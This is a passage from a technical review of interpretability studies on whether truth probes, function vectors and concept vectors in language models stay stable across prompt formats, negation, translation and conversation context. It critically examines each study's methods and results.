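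Proponents of this view compare probes trained and tested on the same format, rather than probes transferred from one format to another. Retraining a probe on the new format removes several possible causes of failure. The new probe has its own threshold, so a constant offset in the activations doesn't lower its score. It can also fit a rotated direction, and it doesn't depend on shortcuts that existed only in the original text. A lower score then suggests that the representation has weakened or that the model's judgment about which statements are true has changed, though the probe may also have learned less well from noisier examples.

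### Ten models and four kinds of unfamiliar text

Haller and colleagues tested ten models, which they count as four families: four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, two Gemma 3 models (4 and 12 billion), two OLMo models (both 7 billion, one of them instruction-tuned) and two OLMo 2 models (7 and 13 billion). Their abstract mentions five datasets, but their methods and results cover four. True-False consists of simple statements about topics such as cities and animals. The other three are question sets: MMLU, from which the main analysis used 11 subjects; OpenBookQA, whose questions often need some reasoning; and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. For these three, they joined each question to one of its candidate answers, and the probe had to classify the pair as correct or incorrect.

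They made the text unfamiliar with typos (one to five random character edits), punctuation noise (a stray symbol every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters), inverted word order ("Much to learn, you still have") and machine translation into French and Spanish. They also negated the statements, which makes the true ones false and the false ones true.

Punctuation noise is the closest of these alterations to a change of format because it keeps all the original letters, whereas typos damage words and translation replaces them. Haller and colleagues did not vary templates, field names or answer layouts, so their results apply to prompt format only indirectly. If a model's representation of truth weakens whenever text looks unfamiliar, an unfamiliar template should weaken it too.

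To put such different alterations on one scale, they measured the average perplexity of each version of a dataset. The perplexity of a text with *N* tokens is

exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log *P*(token | earlier tokens)).

A model that gave every token a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10. Text that resembles the training data should usually have a lower perplexity than text that doesn't.

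Most models' training data isn't public, but OLMo's is, so Haller and colleagues could check whether perplexity reflects unfamiliarity. For every sequence of six tokens in a statement, they counted how often it occurs in Dolma, the OLMo training corpus, and took the logarithm of the average count. Across twelve versions of True-False, this measure correlated at −0.69 with the perplexity of OLMo-7B Instruct. Perplexity is therefore a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for unfamiliarity.

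Haller and colleagues also found the decline when they used the counts in place of perplexity, with slopes of 0.91 for a non-linear probe and 0.36 for the model's own verdicts. The slopes are positive because a higher count means more familiar text. They call this decline more pronounced than the one they found with perplexity, but the perplexity slopes they compare it with match those they list for Llama-3.1-8B. The slopes they list for OLMo-7B Instruct itself are −1.37 and −0.54, so for that model the counts confirm the decline but show a shallower one.

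Haller and colleagues used three methods to read truth from each model. A linear probe and a non-linear probe (a small neural network with three hidden layers) both used the activation at the last token of the statement. For these probes, they tried six of the model's layers (four in the smallest model), picked the one that worked best on the original text and kept it for the altered versions. The third method, P(True), needs no training. They showed the model six solved examples, asked whether a new statement was (A) correct or (B) incorrect, and divided the probability of "A" by the combined probability of "A" and "B".

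### How fast the readings declined

On the original True-False statements, all three readings of Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The non-linear probe's AUROC on the four original datasets ranged from 0.75 to 0.98. These scores fell as the text became less familiar. Haller and colleagues measure each decline by the slope of a line fitted to AUROC against average perplexity, so a more negative slope means a faster decline.

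| Model | True-False, probe | TruthfulQA, probe | OpenBookQA, probe | MMLU, probe | True-False, P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.71 | −0.78 | −0.44 | −0.47 | −0.12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.45 | −0.75 | −0.73 | −1.30 | −0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 | −0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 | −0.37 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.29 | −0.08 |
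| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | +0.08 | −0.19 |
| OLMo-7B Base | −1.45 | −0.45 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.07 |
| OLMo-7B Instruct | −1.37 | −0.38 | −0.50 | −0.49 | −0.54 |
| OLMo-2-7B | −0.68 | −0.54 | −0.66 | −1.66 | −0.70 |
| OLMo-2-13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 | −0.70 |

The probe columns are for the non-linear probe. The linear probe gave a similar picture for Llama-3.1-8B, with slopes of −0.46, −0.42, −0.87 and −1.89 on the four datasets. (The paper's text and tables disagree about which of the two probes had −0.43 on True-False and which had −0.46.)

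Llama-3.1-70B had the steepest decline on every dataset, and Haller and colleagues suggest that scale may make representations less robust. But the P(True) slope was shallower for the 70-billion-parameter Llama (−0.37) than for the 3-billion-parameter one (−0.71). If the largest model could still judge many altered statements correctly, the information it needed must still have been somewhere in its activations, even if a probe at one layer and one token missed it.

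The size of the slopes is also hard to interpret. Haller and colleagues call them standardized, but in a regression with one predictor, a slope standardized on both variables equals the correlation, which can't be below −1. A slope of −5.30 must be on some other scale. If that scale depends on each model's perplexity, a model with lower perplexity on altered text would have a steeper slope for the same loss of AUROC. Larger models generally predict text better, so this could account for part of the 70-billion-parameter model's result.

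Gemma 3 4B is an exception to the conclusion that truth representations degrade in every model. All four of its non-linear slopes lie within about one standard error of zero. A flat slope can mean that the representation is robust, or that the probe worked so poorly on the original data that its score had little room to fall. Haller and colleagues left Llama-3.2-1B out of their comparison of model sizes because its AUROC on the original data was only 0.59. The linear probe for Gemma 3 4B probably had the same problem and scored at chance throughout. Its slope was 0.00 with a standard error of 0.00 on all four datasets, and heavy punctuation noise is unlikely to leave a working probe's score unchanged.

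The starting point also matters in their comparison of MMLU subjects in Llama-3.1-8B. They mention electrical engineering as an unfamiliar subject that the model nevertheless represents robustly, with a slope of −0.20, but its AUROC started at 0.64. Sociology and high-school world history make a fairer comparison because they started at similar AUROCs, 0.80 and 0.83. Their slopes were −0.57 and −2.04. However, the world history items were about ten times as long as the sociology items, and Haller and colleagues note that subjects with long texts sometimes declined faster.

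Results were no more robust for more familiar subjects. Haller and colleagues take this as a sign that adding training text on a subject may do little to make knowledge of it robust. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) does link familiarity to stability, but it uses a different kind of test. It keeps the wording of the statements fixed, relabels as true some statements that are neither true nor false, retrains the probe, and counts how many true statements the probe no longer classifies as true.

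### Correct answers, translation and negation

To test whether the decline came mainly from facts that the model hardly knew, Haller and colleagues selected the MMLU questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in a standard benchmark run. AUROC was higher on this subset, but it fell about as fast as on the full set. The slopes were −0.67 against −0.53 for the non-linear probe and −0.67 against −0.59 for P(True). The researchers conclude that a correct benchmark answer doesn't imply a robust representation of the fact behind it. But the model gave those answers to the original wording and may have misjudged the altered versions, so some of the decline could reflect changed judgments instead of a weaker encoding.

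For typos, punctuation noise and inverted word order, AUROC fell more as perplexity rose. The French and Spanish translations were hardly more perplexing than the English originals, yet they lowered AUROC by more than expected from their perplexity. Haller and colleagues infer that representations can degrade even when text stays close to the model's training data. The model may connect some facts less firmly to French sentences than to English ones. Another possible cause is mistranslation, which can make a true statement false without changing its label.

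Negation left the AUROC of both probes unchanged but noticeably lowered P(True). Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, reports a similar split between activations and answers in open-weight models that had not yet been trained as assistants. Probes could decode the truth of negated statements almost perfectly in every model, but several models' answers did not use that information, and assistant training corrected the answers. A wrong answer to a negated statement therefore doesn't show that the model failed to represent whether the statement was true.

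Haller and colleagues argue that fragile representations probably play a key part in models' sensitivity to prompts, but they don't rule out other causes. They acknowledge that some of their alterations are less natural than others. Users rarely put a symbol after every fifth character, for example, and the researchers added such noise to make text unfamiliar, not to imitate real use. They would have preferred natural but unusual phrasings, but found these hard to generate automatically while preserving the meaning. The evidence is therefore strongest for damaged text, and ordinary template changes may have a much smaller effect.

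### Whether the inconsistency lies in the model

Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) found that probes trained on ordinary statements failed on negated ones, and attributed this to limitations of the probing methods. Haller and colleagues also attribute the failure to the trained probe, since their own probes did well when trained on negated statements. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue instead, in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, that the inconsistency is in the model, and that a simple probe is enough to find the direction of truth in a model that has a consistent one.

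The main experiment trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, such as chemical symbols and inventors' home countries, and tested them on negated statements about the same facts. It covered eight Llama models and four types of probe: logistic regression, a linear support vector machine (which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples), a probe based on the difference between class averages, and a small neural network.

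In the two 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, the probes failed on all six topics. They succeeded on four topics in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, the choice of probe made little difference. Bao and colleagues conclude that the result depends much more on the model than on the probing method, and that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

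"Success" here means only that the AUROC was above 0.5, so a probe at 0.55 would pass. The criterion also doesn't distinguish a probe that ranks examples in reverse from one that ranks them at chance.

As a control, they replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained the same four probes on statements about animals. The AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 with the real weights. This rules out the possibility that the probes created the truth signal themselves, but the signal could still be something that correlates with truth in simple sentences rather than truth itself.

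Algebra can help reconcile the two verdicts on negation. Suppose a true affirmative statement has the activation *g* + *p* and a false one −(*g* + *p*). The vector *g* points towards truth whatever the wording, and *p* is a perpendicular vector whose sign negation reverses. A true negated statement is then at *g* − *p* and a false one at −(*g* − *p*). A probe trained on affirmative statements has *w* = *g* + *p*, so it gives a true negated statement the score

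(*g* + *p*) · (*g* − *p*) = |*g*|² − |*p*|².

The probe ranks negated statements correctly if *g* is longer than *p*, backwards if *p* is longer, and no better than chance if the two are equally long. A probe trained on negated statements would do well in all three cases, because *g* − *p* and −(*g* − *p*) are far apart. So for the same model, a probe trained on negated statements can score perfectly on them, as Haller and colleagues found, while a probe transferred from another format fails, as Bao and colleagues found.

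In this picture, the model determines the relative lengths of *g* and *p*. But the training data also matter, since a probe trained on both kinds of statement would learn the average direction, *g*, and would work on both. Bao and colleagues are therefore right that the model contributes to the failure, but their experiment doesn't rule out probe overfitting as another cause.

The relative lengths also change from layer to layer. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lies along two directions of this kind. At layer 7, the direction that negation reverses accounted for about 0.38 of this variance and the general direction for about 0.1, which fits the inverted ranking they found in early layers. At layer 12, each accounted for about a third, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more than the other.

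Bao and colleagues probed the base version of Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong, so the probe's partial success on four topics is unsurprising. They chose one layer for each model by comparing the variance between true and false statements with the variance within each group. Some of the apparent difference between weaker and stronger models could come from probing them at layers where the balance between the two directions differs. For Llama-3.1-70B they chose layer 33, whereas Haller and colleagues tried layers 16, 20, 24 and 28 and two layers near the end. The steep decline of that model's probe may be partly due to the gap in the layers Haller and colleagues tried.

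Bao and colleagues also tested changes closer to what this report means by format. They trained probes on plain statements and tested them on MMLU questions with labelled fields for the question, options and answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, these probes generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on the MMLU questions themselves. Adding solved examples to the prompt generally raised accuracy, and getting three of the five examples wrong made almost no difference. For this model, a truth direction learned from plain statements still works after a considerable change of layout. These results support the idea of an inconsistent representation in weaker models and count against it in more capable ones.

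### Readings that flip during a conversation

A probe's reading can also change within a single conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They wrote yes/no questions, half with "yes" as the factual answer and half with "no". After a given context, they appended a question with each possible answer and recorded the activation at the answer token. They trained a logistic regression to predict from these activations whether the answer was factual.

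To summarise how well this direction works in a context, they subtract the non-factual answer's score from the factual answer's score for each question and add up the differences. If this total, the margin, is negative, the wrong answers generally score higher. A constant offset that the context adds to both scores cancels in the subtraction, so it can't make the margin negative.

Their first direction, trained on questions with no preceding text, failed a simple test. They told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of the real answer, and they included two examples of reversed answers. The model's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, and the margin became negative. The direction may have tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the factual one.

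Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data, so that the direction had to separate factual from non-factual answers with or without the opposite-day prompt. They also chose the layer by its performance on held-out generic questions without context, after the opposite-day prompt, and after the conversations they planned to study. Selecting the most stable direction they could find made the test harder for their hypothesis.

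They then replayed two written conversations as if the model had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin for generic questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, stayed roughly the same. For questions about the topic of the conversation, the margin became negative, meaning that the activations of non-factual answers now lay further in the "factual" direction. This flip appeared about a third of the way through the network, as soon as factuality became readable, and persisted in later layers.

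The model's answers changed in a similar way. Its accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras and from 86.4% to 36.4% on questions about consciousness. Its accuracy on general facts was 95.0% after either conversation.

Several variations suggest that the role the model plays matters more than the subject matter. When Lampinen and colleagues had the model take part in the consciousness conversation instead of replaying a script, the readings flipped in much the same way. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the readings swung back and forth as the model took each side. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed them, and a story about a language model becoming conscious had a modest effect. After the chakras conversation, one more exchange, in which the model criticised its earlier replies, partly reversed the flip.

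The flip also varied with model size. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version changed little. If this pattern holds, stability in a small model is weak evidence of stability in a larger one. But Lampinen and colleagues point out that the smallest model may have been worse at using the context.

They interpret the results as role-play, in which the model reorganises its representations to fit the part it is playing, and not as a change in what it believes. The old direction still worked for generic questions, such as the one about sound in a vacuum. If the conversation had rotated the direction of truth as a whole, the old direction would have stopped working for all questions. The model therefore seems to have moved particular claims from one side to the other, which would be a changed judgment rather than a rotation.

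A conversation also changes more than the format, because it adds claims and positions and gives the model a role. The story experiments suggest that adding a long text to the prompt isn't enough to flip the readings, so a cosmetic change should have even less effect. The study provides good evidence that a fixed direction doesn't always match the facts, but only indirect evidence about prompt formats.

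Lampinen and colleagues also tried to steer the model by adding a vector to its activations. They had measured the factuality direction after the answer was in place, so for steering they trained a new direction on the token just before the answer to predict whether the answer would be "yes" or "no", again including the opposite-day prompt. With no preceding conversation, adding this vector pushed the model towards "yes", as intended. After the chakras conversation, it pushed the model towards "no" on questions about chakras, though after the consciousness conversation it still pushed towards "yes".

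The reversal occurred in one of the two conversations Lampinen and colleagues tested. It shows that a steering vector can have the opposite effect in a new context even when its designers have trained it to withstand one kind of reversal. As they acknowledge, the experiment doesn't test whether the factuality direction itself influences the model's answers, because the steering vector and the factuality direction come from different positions in the prompt.

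## The view that shared and format-specific representations coexist

On a third view, probe overfitting and a change in the model's representation can both contribute to the failure, because a model can encode the same concept in several ways at once. Some encodings are the same in every format, and others occur in only one. A probe trained in a single format gives most weight to the encodings that best separate its training examples. If those occur only in that format, the probe fails in other formats, even though the model also has a format-independent encoding that the probe gives little weight.

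Suppose a model marks positive examples by moving the activation 1 unit along one axis in every format. It also moves the activation 3 units along a second axis in open-ended prompts, and 3 units along a third axis in multiple-choice prompts. Random variation has a standard deviation of 1 along each axis. A probe whose weights are the difference between the class averages in open-ended prompts has the weights (1, 3, 0). Its AUROC is 0.99 in open-ended prompts and 0.59 in multiple-choice prompts. A probe that used only the first axis would have an AUROC of 0.76 in both. The first probe's AUROC falls to 0.59 even though the probe did not learn a shortcut and the model still represents the concept.

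Most of the direct evidence for this view concerns tasks, such as giving a word's antonym or a country's capital, rather than truth. Tasks are well suited to testing this view because a prompt can specify the same task through worked examples, a written instruction or a multiple-choice question.

### Attention heads and function vectors

Each layer of a language model contains multiple parallel attention heads. Each head applies its own attention pattern to the earlier tokens and adds the resulting vector to the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads and Llama-3.1-70B has 5,120. Because the heads' contributions add up, researchers can examine one head's output separately. They can also use a form of activation patching, replacing that output with the output from another run to see how the model's answer changes.

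Todd and colleagues (2024) used patching to find the heads that matter most when a model infers a task from examples. They took prompts that the model answered correctly, such as a list of countries with their capitals followed by a new country, and averaged each head's output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers among the examples so that the prompt no longer showed the task. They ran the model on the shuffled prompt, replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose:

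effect of head = *P*(correct answer, head replaced) − *P*(correct answer, head unchanged).

They averaged this effect over many prompts and tasks and ranked the heads by it. A task's function vector is the sum of the top heads' average outputs for that task. Adding it to the residual stream can make a model perform the task without any examples. For instance, the antonym vector makes a model continue "fast:" with "slow".

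Researchers have often treated a function vector as the model's representation of a task because the vector changes what the model does. If they are right, the vector for antonyms should be much the same whichever prompt format it comes from.

### Ranking heads by concept

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested this in four models: Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion). They used seven concepts: antonyms, synonyms, categories (apple → fruit), causes and effects (rain → wet), translation, past tenses and plurals. Each concept appeared in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. They wrote 50 prompts for each combination of concept and format, 1,050 in total. The open-ended prompts contained five worked examples and the multiple-choice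 prompts three.

They ranked all the heads by causal effect, averaged over the three formats, and built function vectors from the top ones. They also ranked the heads by how well their outputs group prompts by concept, using a method from neuroscience called representational similarity analysis. To score a head, they

1. recorded its output at the last token of each of the 1,050 prompts,
2. computed the cosine similarity between the outputs for every pair of prompts (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones),
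3. gave each pair a 1 if both prompts illustrated the same concept in whatever format, and a 0 otherwise,
4. took Spearman's rank correlation between the similarities and these ones and zeros.

The score is high when pairs that share a concept tend to be the most similar. Opiełka and colleagues call the sum of the top heads' outputs a concept vector.

Four prompts can illustrate the score. One antonym prompt and one synonym prompt in each of two formats make six pairs, two of which share a concept. If a head's outputs have a similarity of 0.8 for those two pairs and 0 for the rest, the head scores 1. If only the two pairs that share a format are similar, it scores −0.5. If the similarity is 0.6 for pairs that share a format, 0.3 for pairs that share a concept and 0 for the other two, the head scores 0, even though it encodes the concept in the same way in both formats and a linear probe could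 read it. A high score identifies heads whose output depends mainly on the concept, but the score can miss a format-independent encoding in a head that has a stronger format signal.

The five heads with the largest causal effect and the five with the highest concept scores did not overlap in any model, and the two top-20 lists shared between zero and four heads. Both kinds of head occur at similar depths in the network. The top-100 lists, however, shared 28 heads for Llama-3.1-8B, 6 for Llama-3.1-70B and 39 for the smaller Qwen model. Two random lists of 100 would share about 10, 2 and 13 heads, so the overlap is around three times chance in all three models.

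Function vectors grouped prompts mainly by format. In Llama-3.1-70B, the vectors of prompts with the same question type had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, while open-ended and multiple-choice vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal. The vectors still grouped by format when Opiełka and colleagues changed the multiple-choice prompts so that the model had to answer with a word instead of a letter, so the letter answers alone don't explain the grouping.

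Concept vectors grouped prompts mainly by concept, but some grouping by question type remained, with an average similarity of 0.55 within a type. Some of their advantage over function vectors comes from how they were built, since they consist of the heads that scored highest for grouping by concept. The same three formats were used to choose the heads and to show that the resulting vectors were stable. Choosing heads with two formats and testing them on a third would give stronger evidence of format independence.

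### What near-orthogonal vectors leave open

Because function vectors are nearly orthogonal, the causally important heads seem to have no common encoding of a concept. To examine this in Llama-3.1-70B, Opiełka and colleagues isolated the three heads that ranked in the top ten for all three formats. The outputs of these heads grouped by concept within multiple-choice prompts, but outputs for the same concept were still nearly orthogonal between multiple-choice and open-ended prompts. They argue that cosine similarity would have detected a shared linear encoding, so any abstract representation in these heads isn't linearly accessible in a format-independent way.

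This inference is too strong, because cosine similarity compares whole vectors and the format can take up most of a vector. Suppose each function vector is

*v* = √0.9 · *f* + √0.1 · *c*,

where *f* depends only on the format and *c* only on the concept, and all of these have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Two different concepts in the same format then have a similarity of 0.9. The same concept in two formats has a similarity of only 0.1, which most people would call nearly orthogonal. Yet subtracting the synonym vector from the antonym vector within a format cancels *f* and leaves √0.1 · (*c*₁ − *c*₂), which is identical in every format. A probe trained to tell antonym prompts from synonym prompts in one format would work in the other as well, provided that the noise was small.

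The more relevant comparison for probes is between the direction from synonyms to antonyms in open-ended prompts and the corresponding direction in multiple-choice prompts. The similarity of the raw vectors doesn't show whether these two directions are similar.

### Steering with the two kinds of vector

Opiełka and colleagues also compared the vectors by adding them to the model's activations. They wrote ambiguous prompts that mix examples of two tasks, such as three antonym pairs and two translations into French, followed by a new word. The model normally translates the new word. They added a multiple of the antonym function vector or concept vector to the activation at the last token.

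For the word "salty", Llama-3.1-70B gave a probability of 49% to the beginning of the French word *salé* and 2% to "sweet" before steering. The table lists the tokens whose probability rose most, in percentage points, after steering with vectors taken from prompts in each format.

| Format that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
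| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vector from French prompts led the model towards French antonyms (*sucré*, *doux*), and the one from multiple-choice prompts led it towards the bracket that begins an answer such as "(b)". The concept vectors all favoured "sweet". Function vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the larger models towards the French translation about as strongly as those from French prompts did, so the effect isn't specific to French. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that these vectors contain a general signal for translation or a foreign language.

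In another experiment, the ambiguous prompts were in Spanish. Concept vectors taken from English prompts made the Spanish antonym more likely, but not the English one. This is fairly good evidence that the vector encodes "antonym" but not "English", and that the Spanish prompt determines the language of the answer.

Across the seven concepts and four models, function vectors had larger effects when their source format matched the ambiguous prompt, while concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects. Opiełka and colleagues measured consistency by comparing the model's next-token distributions after steering with vectors from matching and non-matching formats. The distributions differed less for concept vectors in every model, and this advantage was greater for multiple-choice than for French prompts. The "salty" case is favourable because the researchers used antonym prompts to choose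 the steering strength and the number of heads.

Concept vectors steer models less strongly than function vectors, which is a serious limitation. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), the first study of concept vectors, tested steering with no examples in the prompt. Function vectors produced the right answer about 50% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B and 58% in the 70-billion-parameter version, compared with 14% and 2% for concept vectors. Concept vectors seem able to strengthen a task that the prompt already suggests, but not to start one. The same study found that steering with concept vectors from multiple-choice prompts was hardly better than no intervention, even though their cosine similarity to vectors from open-ended English prompts was about 0.7. Vectors from French prompts, with a similarity of about 0.8, worked as well as the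 English ones. The later paper got a clear effect from multiple-choice prompts, at least for "salty", so the result depends on choices such as which heads to include.

### Patching from one format into another

Function vector heads may look format-specific only because researchers usually patch activations between prompts in the same format. To test this, Opiełka and colleagues copied head outputs from intact prompts in one format into corrupted prompts in another, for all six ordered pairs of formats in Llama-3.1-70B. For each pair, the five heads with the largest effects included one to four of the original function vector heads and no concept vector heads.

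They conclude that function vector heads are the main cause of the behaviour whatever the format. The evidence is good for patches into open-ended prompts. The strongest single head raised the probability of the correct answer by 41 percentage points when patching from French to English and by 23 points when patching from multiple choice to English. For patches into multiple-choice prompts from English and French, the strongest heads raised it by only 2 points and 1 point respectively. These effects are so small that the ranking of heads is weak evidence about what drives multiple-choice answers.

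The 23-point effect shows that head outputs from multiple-choice prompts help the model answer an open-ended question correctly, even though they are nearly orthogonal to the head outputs from open-ended prompts for the same concept. They must therefore contain something that works in both formats, possibly a small shared component alongside a large format-specific one. Steering in this model adds the vector at ten times its natural size, which also enlarges the format-specific component and may be why steering produced a bracket.

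Opiełka and colleagues offer two explanations for why a model would have both concept vector heads and function vector heads. Concept vector heads might detect the task while function vector heads carry it out. Alternatively, concept vector heads might be a backup that plays little part in ordinary processing. The second explanation remains plausible because the two kinds occur in similar layers and patching experiments have found no effect of concept vector heads. If it's correct, a probe that reads the format-independent encoding could be accurate in every format and still be of little use for predicting what the model will do.

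In the 2025 study, for example, Llama-3.1-70B sometimes had the right concept vector on antonym and category prompts that it answered incorrectly, as well as on those it answered correctly. The comparison used 168 prompts that the model answered correctly and 132 that it answered incorrectly, all open-ended. Some answers marked wrong may have been reasonable, because a word can have several antonyms or belong to several categories.

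These methods don't find a format-independent encoding for every concept. In 2025 Opiełka and colleagues tested "previous" and "next", using lists such as the days of the week and puzzles in which the answer is the letter or word before or after a marker. The best head had a concept score of 0.16 for these, compared with 0.75 for antonyms, categories and translation. But the 70-billion-parameter model answered 98% of the list questions and 62% of the puzzles correctly. So a model can be good at a task in several formats without a common linear representation of it. Opiełka and colleagues acknowledge that the model might represent "previous" and "next" non-linearly, which their method would miss.

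With one worked example, concept vectors grouped prompts by surface features. Grouping by concept improved most when a second example was added. Accuracy and the concept-grouping score rose together up to about five examples, after which the score levelled off.

### Heads whose output names the task

Concept vectors are stable but seem to have little influence on ordinary behaviour. Other research has found heads that work across formats and also influence the answer. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts that describe a task in words ("The capital city of Japan is") with prompts that show examples ("Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at giving antonyms for the same set of words varied by up to a factor of four between prompts.

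Yang and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens to decode a head's output into words. A model multiplies its final activation by a matrix that scores every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens are the most likely to come next. The logit lens multiplies a single head's output by the same matrix. For prompts about capitals, the output of head 25 in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct decoded to "cities" and "towns", whether the prompt described the task or gave examples. For prompts about which company makes a product, it decoded to "companies" and "firms". These words name the kind of answer the task requires. The output of a different set of heads, which Yang and colleagues call retrieval heads, decoded to the answer itself, such as "Tokyo".

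Yang and colleagues call a head a lexical task head for a prompt if at least one of its ten highest-scoring tokens is on a list of words that describe the task, such as "opposite" or "reverse" for antonyms. A head qualifies for a prompting style if it meets this condition on at least 10% of the prompts. This standard is lenient, and the word lists depend on judgment. As a check, they had three other language models generate the lists and found comparable heads.

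Across 17 simple tasks, an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads were shared between instructions and examples. This figure covers only prompts that the model answered correctly, so it doesn't measure how much the heads overlap when a format makes the model fail. Similar tasks also share many of these heads, as the "cities" and "companies" example illustrates. Establishing a shared representation therefore requires comparing the heads' outputs as well as identifying shared heads.

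Yang and colleagues used patching to compare instructions with examples. They gave the model prompts that specified no task, such as "Japan:", and replaced the lexical task heads' outputs with their averages from prompts that did, scaled up by various factors. Accuracy rose by similar amounts whether the averages came from instructions or examples, so the heads' outputs seem to be interchangeable between the two prompt styles. Averages from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect on questions about capitals. The procedure recovered between about 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task.

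### Repairing failed prompts

Yang and colleagues then asked why some prompts fail. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more lexical task heads than failed prompts did, and these heads' outputs were larger on average. Adding examples also increased the number of active heads and the size of their outputs. In 14 of the 17 tasks, at least one of these measures rose with accuracy.

Such a correlation could arise because clear prompts make everything work better, including these heads. They therefore took prompts that the model had answered incorrectly and replaced the lexical task heads' outputs with the averages from successful prompts, again scaled up. This corrected some of the answers. More retrieval heads also began to give the right answer, which suggests that the repair works through them. Because the model had failed on all of these prompts, accuracy could only go up, and a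 few corrections might have come from disturbing a wrong answer by chance. The change in the retrieval heads makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation.

A wrong answer can also come from a competing task. In the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the middle example could pair a product with either its maker or its country. The model answered with a country, America, instead of the intended Dodge. Compared with unambiguous prompts, such prompts activated the heads for the intended task less and the heads for the competing task more. In another test, the examples were lists of numbers that fitted both "choose the even number" and "choose the first number". Accuracy at choosing the even number was 0%, compared with 94% when the examples fitted only that rule. This is hardly a failure of the model, since both rules fitted the examples equally well. In such cases,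 a low score from a probe for the intended task would reflect a change in which task the model inferred.

Scaling up heads associated with Python by a moderate factor while the model was writing JavaScript made it switch to Python 90% of the time. A very large factor made it repeat the word "Python".

### Why another study found mostly different heads

The 73% overlap seems to conflict with earlier work by Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025). In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, they extended function vectors from examples to written instructions and concluded that the two kinds of prompt do not produce a common task representation.

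They had a large model, Llama-3.1-405B, write instructions for about 50 simple tasks. The method was otherwise the same, except that they replaced the shuffled examples with uninformative text of about the same length and probability as the instructions: random tokens, passages from Wikipedia, or instructions for other tasks. The resulting vectors raised accuracy on prompts without instructions from under 20% to over 50% in the best models. But the 20 heads with the largest effects for instructions and the 20 for examples had only four in common in the Llama models with 8 billion parameters, and seven in those with 3 billion.

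Four shared heads out of 20 is a small overlap, but chance alone would give about 0.4 in a model with 1,024 heads. Davidson and colleagues describe the mechanisms as partly overlapping. They also built mixed vectors from the heads found with one kind of prompt and those heads' average outputs on the other kind. All of these worked less well than the ordinary vectors. In most cases, combining heads found with instructions and outputs from examples worked better than the reverse.

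Adding both the instruction vector and the example vector generally worked better than adding either alone, which Davidson and colleagues take as a sign that the two vectors contain complementary information. However, adding the same vector twice worked about as well for some models and tests, so some of the gain came from steering the model more strongly in the same direction.

Both sets of results can be true, because the two studies looked for different heads. Davidson and colleagues ranked heads by their effect on the answer, while Yang and colleagues selected heads whose output names the task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Yang and colleagues found that these lexical task heads mostly did not overlap with the 20 main function vector heads. The model can therefore have one set of heads that it mostly shares between the two prompting styles and another that differs between them. On some tasks,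 the lexical task heads recover as little as 10% of performance, leaving much of the performance to other mechanisms.

The counting methods also widen the gap between the two figures. With a top-20 cutoff, a head that ranks 15th with examples and 30th with instructions counts as unshared even if its role has barely changed. Yang and colleagues used a low threshold instead of a fixed number of heads, which makes overlap easier to find. A head's causal effect also depends on the uninformative prompt used for comparison, and Davidson and colleagues had to use different ones for examples and for instructions. Some heads may matter for repairing a shuffled list of examples but not for replacing a passage of irrelevant text.

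Davidson and colleagues note that their method did not find a common representation, but that this does not prove none exists. The lexical task heads are a good candidate for what the method missed. Both lexical task heads and concept vector heads were more stable across formats than function vector heads, but none of these studies tested whether the two are the same.

### What this means for a probe

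Most probes read the residual stream, so they can pick up the outputs of both kinds of head. Training a probe on one format does not favour the kind whose outputs transfer better to other formats.

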